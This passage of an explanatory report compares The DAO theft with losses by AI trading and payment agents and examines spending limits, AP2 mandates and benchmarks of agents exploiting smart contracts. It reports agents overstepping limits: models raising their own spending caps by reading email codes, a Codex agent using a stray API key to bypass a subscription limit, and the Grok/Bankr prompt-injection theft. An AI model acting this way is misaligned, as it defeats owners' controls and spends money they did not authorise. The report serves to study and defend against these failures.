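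How much judgment an agent uses depends on its job. In another survey titled *SoK*, on AI agents for blockchains, Romandini and colleagues (2025) sort agents by whether the user gives them a question, an instruction or a goal. An agent that only answers questions about a balance cannot spend it. An agent told to exchange one currency for another can get the order wrong. An agent with a goal, such as earning the highest return, also chooses what to buy and when, which leaves more room for mistakes and for outsiders to influence it.

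### Lobstar Wilde

On 19 February 2026 Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, launched a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde on Solana, a blockchain whose currency is SOL. He gave it $50,000 worth of SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million. He also gave it full use of the wallet and of an X account, where it described its trades, according to *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026). COIN360 (2026) reports that members of the public had given the agent about 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, a joke currency associated with it.

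Three days after the launch, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, worth a little over $300, to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent replied that it would laugh if the uncle died, and sent the stranger 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, its entire holding of the token. Soon afterward it posted that it had been trying to send $4.

Pash traced the mistake to a crash. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written as pashpashpash, he describes finding that the agent had been stuck for more than six hours because of an error over the length of a tool's name. He started a new session, which erased the previous conversation. According to SolanaFloor's *ai agent accidentally gifts entire 441 k memecoin holdings*, the agent still had its identity files and long-term notes but had lost its knowledge of the wallet's balance, which was only in the erased conversation. It resumed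 its habit of buying tokens and sending them to people, without taking account of the 52 million it already had. Presumably it sent the whole balance as though the wallet contained only a small recent purchase.

HodlFM (2026) reported a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but had misplaced the decimal point. Pash's account fits better because the agent sent everything it had, and a decimal error would have produced exactly that number only by chance. The match with 4 SOL is also rough, since 52,439 tokens were worth about $440 at the price most reports used.

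Chloe treats the stranger's message as an example of how easily people can manipulate agents. But Pash denied that it was a prompt injection, and the agent's rude reply doesn't suggest that the story had persuaded it. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. But the stranger had asked for 4 SOL, and the agent said it was trying to send even less. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, which HodlFM could not confirm.

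The agent was therefore mistaken about how much its own wallet held. The correct balance was on the blockchain, but nothing made the agent look it up after the restart, and nothing outside the model stopped it from sending everything at once. A few days earlier, the same plea might well have earned the stranger only a few tokens. The DAO's flaw, by contrast, was in its code from the first day, and anyone who found it could exploit it.

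### What the lost tokens were worth

Reported estimates of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000, but the recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. These estimates come from multiplying the number of tokens by a market price, which moved sharply during the day. The table shows the price per token that each figure implies.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Implied price per token |
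|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | What the recipient received | $0.0008 |
| $250,000 | The agent's own post after the transfer | $0.0048 |
| $441,788 | Market price at the time of the transfer | $0.0084 |
| $450,000 | The title of Pash's account | $0.0086 |
| $550,000 | SolanaFloor's later valuation, after the price rose | $0.0105 |

A market price is what the last buyer paid for a small quantity. Few people were trading LOBSTAR, so when the recipient put 5% of the supply up for sale, the buyers at the higher prices quickly ran out. HodlFM reported that the market value of all LOBSTAR tokens fell to about $600,000 before recovering to more than $8 million. At the low point, a 5% share was worth about $30,000.

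The agent could not have sold the tokens for $441,788 either, so $40,000 is the better estimate of what it gave away in cash terms. None of that came from the $50,000 Pash had provided. There are no reports that the recipient returned anything. The publicity pushed the token's price up.

### Grok and Bankr

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, had a wallet that no one at xAI had set up. Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing posts, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

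In March 2025 Grok suggested a name for a new token in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as a request and created the token, DebtReliefBot (DRB). Nothing was stolen, but the episode showed that one model's output could trigger a transaction by another.

On 4 May 2026 someone used the same connection to steal 3 billion DRB. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft from posts and transaction records. The attacker had apparently widened the wallet's powers beforehand by sending it a token that counts as membership of Bankr's club. The attacker then posted a disguised message to Grok, whose public reply turned it into a plain instruction to Bankr's bot, and the bot sent the attacker the DRB.

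Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts it at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said 80% of the funds had been returned. A group called the DRB Task Force objected to this account because the attacker had offered to return the money only after members of the token's community obtained the attacker's personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute.

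Bankr said it did not have custody of the wallet or hold its keys. However, BeInCrypto also reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, while Grok only wrote a post. The failure was therefore in Bankr's software, which was supposed to prevent public text from being treated as permission to spend.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing a malicious instruction to another. The developers left this protection out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stricter version of it and pointed users to other controls, including a setting that stops posts on X from triggering payments.

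This resembles Daian's explanation of the 2016 collapse, in which the split function and the reward function each looked harmless until one called the other. It is ordinary for a chatbot to decode a puzzle and for a payment service to carry out a user's order, but connecting the two caused the trouble. In both cases, the developers also knew about the general hazard and still released software exposed to it.

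There was no faulty contract, though. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, another AI-generated entry, attributes the theft to how the AI interpreted what it read. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) lists The DAO hack first among similar incidents, but this is weak evidence that the two failed in the same way, because the database's software matches incidents by the wording of their descriptions. The next two on the list are an unbalanced computer game and a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages.

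### AIXBT

In March 2025, AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent that posts on X, sent an attacker ether worth $106,200 after a break-in, which makes the loss different from cases where someone talked a model into paying. HodlFM includes it in a list of AI mishaps and says the attacker "prompted" the transfer, but also says the attacker had first broken into the control panel the agent's operator used. The operator said at the time that nobody had manipulated the AI itself.

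Anyone who controls the dashboard can give the agent orders through the channel it is supposed to obey. Better judgment might have helped if the agent could have recognised the payment as suspicious, but a fixed program with the same dashboard would have been just as exposed. The security failure was at the operator's login. There are no reports that AIXBT recovered the money.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

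Hackers stole much more money from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they used an internal AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation.

In the detailed timeline, the AI tool plays a smaller part. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers got into one engineer's computer through a bogus recruitment process in September. On 20 October they used that computer to reach the AI tool, which helped them compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets. One of the two had a credential that allowed new software to run on Binance's systems, and nine days later the attackers used it to run a malicious script against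 the service that signs payments. In the first four minutes, five of Binance's hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet) sent out more than 233 million units of the currency XRP.

The AI tool had some kind of access to other employees' machines, but it did not decide to make these payments, and there is no sign that it had custody of any funds. It is unclear whether the attackers deceived a model or used the access the tool already had. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, so the company evidently thought the access needed fixing.

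Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. The other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, were familiar, and "none of it required a model," he said.

By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

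### An investment fund run by an agent

None of these systems was an investment fund. The closest equivalent to The DAO is a project in which an AI agent invests a pool of investors' money. One example is ai16z, which launched on Solana in October 2024 and presented itself as a venture fund led by an AI version of the investor Marc Andreessen. Like The DAO, it sold tokens to the public and promised to replace fund managers with software.

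It is much less clear what the agent could spend on its own. A fund can advertise an AI manager while a person approves the trades or holds the keys, and its payments would look the same on the blockchain as if the AI had full control.

The software that ai16z's developers built for their agents, now called ElizaOS, can also restrict them. Romandini and colleagues describe components that calculate a risk score for each proposed transaction, based on market conditions and the token's past performance, and block the transaction if the score is too poor. We can't tell from this description whether the fund used these components, but the advertising alone isn't enough to conclude that the agent had free use of the investors' money.

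Truth Terminal, one of the first AI agents with assets worth more than $1 million, also had restrictions. Chloe notes that its 2024 design kept a gatekeeping mechanism, unlike the unrestricted wallet that Pash gave Lobstar Wilde. So the best-known agents with large sums may have been less free to spend than their publicity implied, and their record is weak evidence of how an unrestricted AI fund would fare.

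In September 2025, Buterin warned on X that if people used an AI to allocate funding, applicants would fill as many places as they could with text meant to override its instructions and get them all the money. He preferred an open market in which many models compete and human juries check their decisions.

The problem he warns of is especially serious for a fund, because an agent choosing between projects has to read what the applicants have written, and they have the most to gain by misleading it. The DAO's contractors also wrote their own proposals, but a dishonest contractor would have had to persuade thousands of investors and get past the curators. With an AI manager, that contractor might need to find only one wording that works.

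### Were these just permission errors?

Nearly all of these losses can be described without mentioning judgment. Pash let an experimental program send everything in its wallet. Bankr treated any post from Grok's account as a valid order. AIXBT's attacker gained access to the operator's controls, and a Binance engineer's computer held a credential with excessive permissions. CryptoSlate thinks the Bankr theft is best understood as a failure of control, since Bankr's documentation already described options such as lists of permitted recipients. Security engineers were dealing with excessive permissions long before language models, so perhaps agents need the usual precautions rather than a new theory.

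The comparison with 2016 supports this argument up to a point. There was no limit on how much money could leave The DAO through splits in a day, or on how much Lobstar Wilde could send in a single payment. A limit would have reduced either loss, regardless of the cause.

But almost any theft looks like a permission error in hindsight, because a system that isn't allowed to pay can't lose money. A more useful question is what would have happened if the model had judged correctly and everything else had stayed the same. Lobstar Wilde would have made a small gift. Grok would have declined to repeat the instruction, or Bankr's bot would have recognised that the instruction did not reflect the wishes of the wallet's owner, and the DRB would have stayed where it was. Judgment therefore mattered in both cases, even though tighter permissions would also have helped.

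The Bankr case is a little awkward for this test because it is hard to say what the owner wanted. Nobody at xAI was using the wallet, and the order came from the right account under Bankr's rule. The bot followed that rule, but the rule was a poor guide to whether anyone had authorised the payment. The case fits Buterin's 2016 account of theft as a gap between implementation and intent fairly well, although the fault was in a rule about whom to obey rather than in the arithmetic of a withdrawal.

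Better judgment by a model would probably not have made much difference at AIXBT or Binance. The AIXBT attacker used the operator's own controls, and the Binance payments went out through stolen credentials. These cases show AI systems becoming part of ordinary break-ins, but they are weak evidence that agents fail in a new way.

The public record therefore strongly supports one half of the view and partly supports the other. None of the four losses came from a smart contract that miscounted what it owed, as The DAO did. But a model's mistaken or manipulated judgment was decisive in only two, both small. Even at the highest values reported at the time, Lobstar Wilde and Grok's wallet lost about $650,000 between them, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the thieves took from Binance. Four cases that attracted press coverage can't show how common each cause is. The two losses may also have been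 small mainly because people have so far given little money to agents that decide for themselves, rather than because those agents would look after it well.

The table sorts the cases by main cause, with The DAO for comparison.

| Case | Main cause | What else contributed | Amount taken | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The DAO**, June 2016 | Code flaw: payment before the balance changed | No limit on withdrawals and no way to pause them | 3.6 million ether, about $45–72 million | Returned through the hard fork |
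| **AIXBT**, March 2025 | Permission error: an outsider gained the operator's access | The agent could send funds on orders from the dashboard | $106,200 | None reported |
| **Lobstar Wilde**, February 2026 | Misjudgment: the agent did not take account of its existing balance | Permission error: no limit on a single payment | $441,788 on paper, about $40,000 when sold | None reported |
| **Grok and Bankr**, May 2026 | Manipulation: a disguised instruction passed through Grok | Permission error: Bankr accepted Grok's posts as orders | $150,000–200,000 | 80%, according to Bankr |
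| **Binance**, October 2026 | Permission error: stolen credentials with too much power | Fake recruitment, malware and access through an internal AI tool | $6.3 billion | About $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted by 3 November |

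## The case that limits written in code can contain an AI agent

Lobstar Wilde could send away its whole holding by mistake because no software outside the model limited the size of a payment. Some engineers conclude that an owner shouldn't have to trust a model's judgment at all, because a spending policy can block any payment that breaks its rules. The model may still misinterpret a request, or a fraudster may trick it, but it can lose only what the rules allow.

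*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) assumes that outsiders can mislead any agent that reads emails, documents or web pages, so it focuses on what the owner can guarantee about the payments a misled agent makes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* calls this approach "bounded autonomy" and argues that it makes agents more useful, because owners can safely delegate more to them.

### How the limits work

A cap sets the most an agent can send in one payment or over a period. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, lets owners of its agent wallets set caps per payment, day, week and month. A cap per payment stops a single huge mistake, but only a cap over a period stops the agent from emptying the wallet in many small payments.

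Caps can also add up in ways the owner doesn't expect. The payments company Dakota points out in its documentation that if each payee has a separate cap, every new payee raises the total the agent can spend. With a cap of $200 a day for each of five payees, the agent can spend $1,000 a day. Adding a sixth payee raises that to $1,200, even though no payee's cap has changed. Dakota therefore requires an overall cap before anyone adds a payee.

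A list of allowed payees limits whom an agent can pay, as the curators' list did for The DAO. Someone who tricks the agent can't collect the money unless they are already on the list. The list doesn't stop an approved seller from overcharging. It also protects only the payments that are checked against it, and The DAO's code didn't check splits against the curators' list.

The owner can also keep the main key and give the agent a second one, often called a session key, that allows only certain payments and expires at a set time. A thief who copies the session key can make only the payments it still allows and doesn't gain permanent control of the account.

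Some wallets require more than one signature to approve a payment, such as signatures from any two of three keys. If the agent has one key, the owner another and a separate checking service the third, the agent can't pay alone. Algithami reports that developers have moved towards shared signing because of the danger of a single stolen key. The signers have to be independent, because two agents that run on the same model may well accept the same false information.

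An Ethereum user can combine all these rules in a smart account, which is a smart contract that serves as someone's account. A valid signature is enough to move money from an ordinary account, but a smart account has code that determines which signatures count, for which payments and until when. The agent can propose any transaction, but the network rejects whatever the code doesn't allow. In Ghosh's tests, the extra checks typically added between ten cents and three dollars to the cost of a transaction, depending on the price of gas.

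### The Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent pays by card, the shop and the companies that handle the payment need to know the limits the user has set. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, on 16 September 2025 to give them a common way to check. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a textbook chapter, reports more than sixty partners at the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. According to the documentation for FARIGATE, a program that checks AP2 payments, Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in.

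AP2 is built around mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A user who is present simply approves the finished purchase. For a user who is not, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a longer procedure:

1. The agent turns the user's request into a set of limits. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows these to the user for approval. The signed limits are called open mandates.
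2. The agent chooses the goods, and the shop signs a record of the basket and the price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact purchase and sends them along with the open ones.
4. The shop checks the purchase against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Either one refuses if the agent has gone beyond a limit.

The specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. It requires all the checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses language models for its other work.

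According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user can limit the amount, the payees, the dates, the number of payments and the total budget. The sample mandate in the documentation lets an agent pay one shop up to $200 within an hour, and the agent uses it for a $199 purchase. A signature alone can't enforce a total budget, because someone has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent and check each new payment against it.

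### How much a cap can save

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent with free use of $50,000 can lose all of it in one payment. If software outside the model limits the agent to $200 a day, and the owner checks the account every three days, the agent can lose about $600 between checks. The general rule is:

largest loss between checks = daily cap × days between checks, up to the whole balance

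| Daily cap | How often the owner checks | Largest loss before the owner can react |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every 3 days | $50,000 |
| $200 | Every 3 days | $600 |
| $200 | Every 30 days | $6,000 |
| $5,000 | Every 3 days | $15,000 |
| $200 | Never | $50,000, after 250 days |

The $600 total is approximate because it depends on when the cap resets. If it resets at midnight, an agent can spend $800 between noon on Monday and noon on Thursday, since that period includes four dates.

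A cap also restricts honest spending. An agent that has to trade $20,000 a day can't work under a $200 limit, so the agents that handle the most money need the highest caps, which give the least protection. The DAO would have faced the same trade-off. If its code had let no more than 1% of the fund leave each day, the attacker could have taken about 120,000 ether on 17 June 2016 instead of 3.6 million. But honest investors who wanted to leave that day would have had to compete with the attacker for the same allowance.

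The $600 figure depends on three assumptions: the agent can't change the cap, the code that enforces the cap is correct, and the agent has no other way to get the money.

### Buterin's limit on the size of a contract

On the day of The DAO theft, Buterin recommended a cruder limit, which was to avoid writing contracts holding more than about $10 million, at least until people had more experience with bugs or better tools. The DAO had raised fifteen times that amount. He made an exception for systems such as Maker's token MKR, whose value depends on what people outside Ethereum agree to recognise, because their users could easily agree to replace a faulty version.

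Buterin's limit applied to how much a contract held, whereas a daily cap applies to how fast money leaves. His limit works even if the contract's code is wrong. An owner can do the same with an agent by putting $600 in its wallet and keeping the other $49,400 somewhere it can't reach. The agent can then lose no more than $600, even if there is no spending policy or the policy fails. The owner has to refill the wallet by hand, though, because automatic refills would put the other $49,400 at risk again.

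Buterin now suggests a daily limit for wallets run by AI as well. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he considers it reasonable to let an agent spend $100 a day without a person's confirmation. He says owners should also restrict the number of transactions and the data attached to them, because an agent could leak private information through a payment of any size.

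### Agents that raised their own caps

Breckenridge and colleagues, a group from Cornell Tech and Yale that includes Juels, tested whether agents would leave their own spending caps alone. They gave each agent a Circle wallet holding $10 in USDC, with a cap of one cent a day. To raise the cap, the user had to enter a one-time code that Circle sent by email. The agent could browse the web and read the user's email, so it could get the code too.

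The agent had to pay three invoices of one cent each, but its spending cap was too low for it to pay them all that day. The researchers ran this task 20 times with each of ten models. The instructions did not mention the cap, and nobody tried to manipulate the agent.

Nine of the ten models raised their own cap in at least one run. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which always paid what the cap allowed and told the user about the remaining invoices. The behavior of the other nine varied a good deal between models and between runs of the same model, and more capable models were not clearly better or worse.

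In a second experiment, an outsider's email encouraged the agent to raise the cap. The number of models that raised it fell to seven, because some recognised the email as suspicious and became more careful. In a third, the agent only had to summarise an inbox containing emails from an outsider posing as the user. Five models raised the cap and paid the outsider. Most of the successful attacks were on Qwen and DeepSeek models, while the GPT and Claude models largely resisted.

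PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) leads with the finding that nine models raised their caps, but nobody tricked the models in that experiment. A model counted if it raised its cap in at least one of 20 runs, so the figure doesn't mean that agents did so nine times out of ten.

The models may have been trying to help. The user had asked them to pay the invoices, nobody had told them to leave the cap alone, and the sums were trivial. An explicit ban or a larger sum might have changed the result. But the limit failed, even though a limit outside the model is meant to hold whatever the model decides.

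Circle's software enforced the cap correctly until someone supplied a valid code to change it. The design was weak because the agent could get the code, and Breckenridge and colleagues say other companies' wallets use similar designs. Circle has since warned users not to give an agent access to the inbox that receives the codes.

The researchers also prove that a warning isn't enough if every message between the owner and the wallet service passes through a computer the agent controls. In that case, no procedure can accept all the owner's approvals and reject all the agent's imitations, because the agent can see whatever the owner would see and send whatever the owner would send. A secure system therefore needs something outside the agent's control, such as a phone that can prove it created its own secret key.

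### Mistakes in the limiting code

The software that enforces a limit can have bugs too. To apply a daily cap, the code needs an accurate record of what the agent has already spent. If the code made each payment before updating that record, it would repeat The DAO's mistake.

Simpler errors could be just as expensive. AP2's documentation defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A programmer who reads the maximum as dollars would enforce a limit a hundred times higher than one who reads it as cents.

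Ghosh made a subtler mistake in the first draft of a guard for smart accounts. The guard tries out each proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and refuses it if the result would break the spending policy. Because the blockchain can change between the trial and the payment, the guard also attaches conditions to the transaction. If the real result doesn't meet them, the smart account cancels the whole transaction.

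The first draft of the guard treated the amount the agent sent as the amount the payee received. Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer, so part of a payment could go to the token's owner without the guard counting it as a loss. An independent audit found the flaw, and Ghosh added a check on the amount received. In ten test attacks of this kind, the guard stopped all ten with the check and none without it.

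The corrected guard stopped 131 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of 120 honest ones. A plain list of allowed contracts and payees stopped 100 of the harmful scenarios and allowed 100 of the honest ones. Ghosh also asked a language model to review the proposed transactions in a subset of the scenarios. The model stopped 58% of the attacks, compared with 93% for the guard.

These results support relying on fixed code instead of a second model. But Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, and ran everything on a test network, so the percentages don't predict how well the guard would do against real thieves.

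A guard like this is probably easier to write correctly than The DAO was. It has only about 300 lines of code, not counting the smart account, and Ghosh could state exactly what it was supposed to guarantee, which nobody had done for The DAO's split function.

### Other routes to the money

A cap on one wallet does not limit what the agent can spend elsewhere. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes such a case involving Codex, the company's coding agent. The agent had used up its subscription allowance, but the folder where it was working held a key to OpenAI's metered service, which charges for each use. By the user's account, the agent wrote a program to continue the work through that service and ran up $453 in one day.

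The subscription limit did stop the agent from getting anything more from the subscription. But the user had left the key in the folder for another program to use, and had assumed from experience with a different product that agents ask before they spend money.

Ghosh's guard has the same limitation. It doesn't protect the wallet if the agent holds the key and can make payments without going through the guard. It also doesn't cover permissions the agent signs outside the blockchain, which someone else could use later to take tokens.

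### Within the limits and still wrong

The nine attacks that got past Ghosh's guard all followed its rules for individual transactions. The agent made a long series of currency exchanges at slightly bad prices, and no single loss was big enough for the guard to block. A $5,000 budget for each session stopped the losses after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760.

The budget resets every session, so a patient attacker could take more money in later sessions. It also counts ordinary trading costs as losses. In a separate test, it rejected nine of 200 ordinary transactions.

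Agents can waste smaller sums without an elaborate attack. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well twelve models spent a client's money on information for financial decisions. Three completed 79 of 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine fell for a simulated seller's trap at least once. Most of the successful traps were repeat charges or prices above the list price.

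The researchers estimate that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, wasted $21 of every $100, and the worst, GPT-6 Luna, wasted $70.80. These figures include the cost of running the model and account for poor research answers, so they do not measure fraud alone. An agent that spent its full $200 daily cap and wasted 21% of it would still lose over $15,000 in a year without exceeding the cap.

Critics of payment mandates worry about losses from payments that the user authorised. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, but the family didn't get the holiday they wanted. A signed mandate can prove what the user authorised,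 but not that the agent understood it or acted in the user's interest.

Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and to say when the agent has to ask the user, such as before it books anything non-refundable. She also wants the industry to settle in advance who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but makes a bad choice.

Better mandates would prevent some of these mistakes. Software can easily check whether a booking is refundable, and AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limits. But nobody can list everything that might spoil a holiday, and Buterin raised the same kind of problem with smart contracts in 2016.

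The agent can also make a mistake before anyone signs the mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, concludes that false product data or misleading messages can steer an agent towards a purchase the user did not intend. All the signatures would still be valid.

Aashis Luitel gives a different example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop, the AI company and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of those records connects the charge to the user's instruction.

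AP2 could prevent this purchase if the shop required a mandate, because the user never signed one. But in Luitel's example, the shop accepts a general permission that the user may have given weeks earlier. This is closer to the Codex case than to the ruined holiday, because the agent has another route to the money. The card industry is also working on the problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for the companies in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised.

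### Which losses the limits bound

Limits in code work best against sudden, large losses. They are much less effective against bad purchases that look normal, and they don't protect money the agent can reach some other way.

| Kind of loss | What the limits can do |
|---|---|
| One large mistaken payment | Bound it with a cap per payment or per day |
| Payment to a stranger who tricks the agent | Prevent it with a list of payees, or bound it with a cap |
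| Theft of the agent's key | Bound it by the key's remaining time and powers |
| Many small overcharges or bad trades | Bound them with a total budget, until the budget resets |
| A purchase the user did not want | Bound the cost, but rarely prevent the purchase |
| Payments after the agent raises its own cap | Nothing, except that it can't spend more than the wallet holds |
| Payments that a flaw in the limiting code lets through | Nothing, except that it can't spend more than the wallet holds |
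| Spending through another account or key | Nothing |

These limits protect the agent's owner but may do little for other people. The pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine takes its money from strangers, and an agent might be able to publish the contract for less than $200. A daily cap would then limit the owner's losses but not the victims'. A smart account that blocked the agent from publishing new contracts would protect the victims better, but an owner who is profiting from the scheme has little reason to set one up.

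## What an audit can establish about a contract and about an AI agent

A spending limit protects an agent's owner only if the code that enforces it is correct, and few owners can judge that themselves. They usually rely on an audit, an independent review of code or of a system's behaviour before anyone trusts it with money. A smart contract is much easier to audit than an AI agent because its code contains every rule for paying out money, and those rules will be the same during a theft as they were during the audit.

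### Three ways to check a contract

Auditors still do much of their work by reading code. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes eight projects that the security firm Dedaub reviewed, ranging from a few hundred lines of code to more than 12,000. Each took two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days. By this standard, the five-day review that Slock.it bought in 2016 was short but not unusually so. A human reader can notice that a rule is unfair or makes no business sense, even if the code carries it out correctly. But the result depends on how carefully the auditors read and which parts the client asked them to review.

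Software can also search the paths a program might take, a method called symbolic execution. The tool treats each input as an unknown, as in algebra, rather than running the code with particular numbers. Suppose a contract pays a withdrawal w if it is no larger than the balance b, and otherwise refuses. An ordinary test with b = 10 and w = 5 checks only that case. Symbolic execution follows both paths, w ≤ b and w > b, and checks whether any values on either path could lead to a bad outcome, such as a payment larger than the balance.

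Each independent yes-or-no decision doubles the number of paths through a program, so 20 of them produce 2^20 paths, or just over a million. Calls to other contracts add more. Tools therefore stop searching at some point. They also check only for the kinds of bad outcome that their developers have described.

Formal verification can prove that a contract has a stated property for every path and every input. But the proof depends on assumptions about how other contracts will behave, so it may not hold once a developer connects the contract to another.

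### The record since 2016

Four months after the theft from The DAO, researchers in Singapore presented Oyente, one of the first symbolic execution tools for Ethereum. Luu, Chu and colleagues ran it on 19,366 existing contracts for *Making Smart Contracts Smarter*, and it flagged 8,833 of them, or 46%. The flagged contracts held about 3 million ether, then worth about $30 million. Oyente could detect The DAO's flaw and several other kinds of flaw, such as payments that depend on the order of transactions in a block.

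A flag meant that a contract might have a flaw, not that anyone could profit from it. Still, Luu and colleagues thought their results showed why people had to check contracts before launching them. Oyente needed only the compiled code, which Ethereum stores publicly, so anyone could run it on a stranger's contract to warn the owner or to look for something to steal.

Thieves still steal from audited contracts. In November 2025, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues, an attacker exploited a rounding error in the code of Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, and took more than $120 million. Security firms had audited Balancer's contracts. The loss was larger than The DAO's, with each valued at the time of the theft.

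Familiar mistakes also still occur. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) collected 22 thefts from a period of roughly three weeks starting in mid-February 2026, each caused by a single serious flaw in a contract. All or nearly all of the AI agents they tested could spot six of the flaws. Peng and colleagues associate these six with well-known patterns, which they say include recursive calls. An automated scan before launch would probably have caught these six flaws.

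### AI agents that rob test contracts

SCONE-bench measures how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts. Xiao and colleagues built it in a research programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that people robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets the code and an hour to take the money on a private copy of the blockchain, so no real funds are at risk.

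Ten models, with eight tries each, succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the real thefts, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves had robbed after that data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of these, or 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. Two of the contracts accounted for 92% of that money.

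Xiao and colleagues went too far in concluding from SCONE-bench that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 by themselves. The benchmark leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, as the Binance theft later did. It also includes only contracts known to be vulnerable, which a real thief would first have to find.

The researchers tested this harder task on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each found two new flaws, and the simulated thefts were worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The profit in October 2025 was only $109 per flaw, but the researchers expected costs to fall sharply.

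Newer models are much better at exploiting contracts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported since the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The amount Anthropic's best models can take has been doubling about every three weeks since late 2025, although a total based on 12 contracts depends heavily on the few that held the most money.

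### EVMbench and its critics

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 to test how well AI agents can both defend and attack contracts. *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built from 117 serious flaws found in 40 audits, mostly public contests where independent auditors compete to find mistakes. An agent may have to report the flaws in a project, repair them without breaking anything else, or use them to take money from a test copy.

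GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on the thefts, while GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Agents were worse at defence. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports best scores at launch of 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw, which is enough for a theft but leaves an audit incomplete.

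The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) checked part of EVMbench's answer key and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit. In one case, whoever approved the answer had recognised the well-known pattern of a recursive-call flaw without working out its effect. The contract let a recipient call again before it had updated its records, but it eventually subtracted the amount for every call. Current versions of Solidity cancel the whole transaction if a subtraction would take a balance below zero, so a recipient could not withdraw more than they owned. This safeguard would not have protected The DAO, because its code set the balance to zero instead of subtracting.

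Peng and colleagues repeated the EVMbench tests in March 2026 with more combinations of models and agent software. The best combination found 47.5% of the flaws, close to the original result, but the models' rankings changed a lot. On the 22 recent thefts, the best agent found 65% of the flaws. The researchers also asked five agents to carry out the thefts, and all 110 attempts failed. They took this as evidence that finding a flaw is not the main obstacle for an AI thief.

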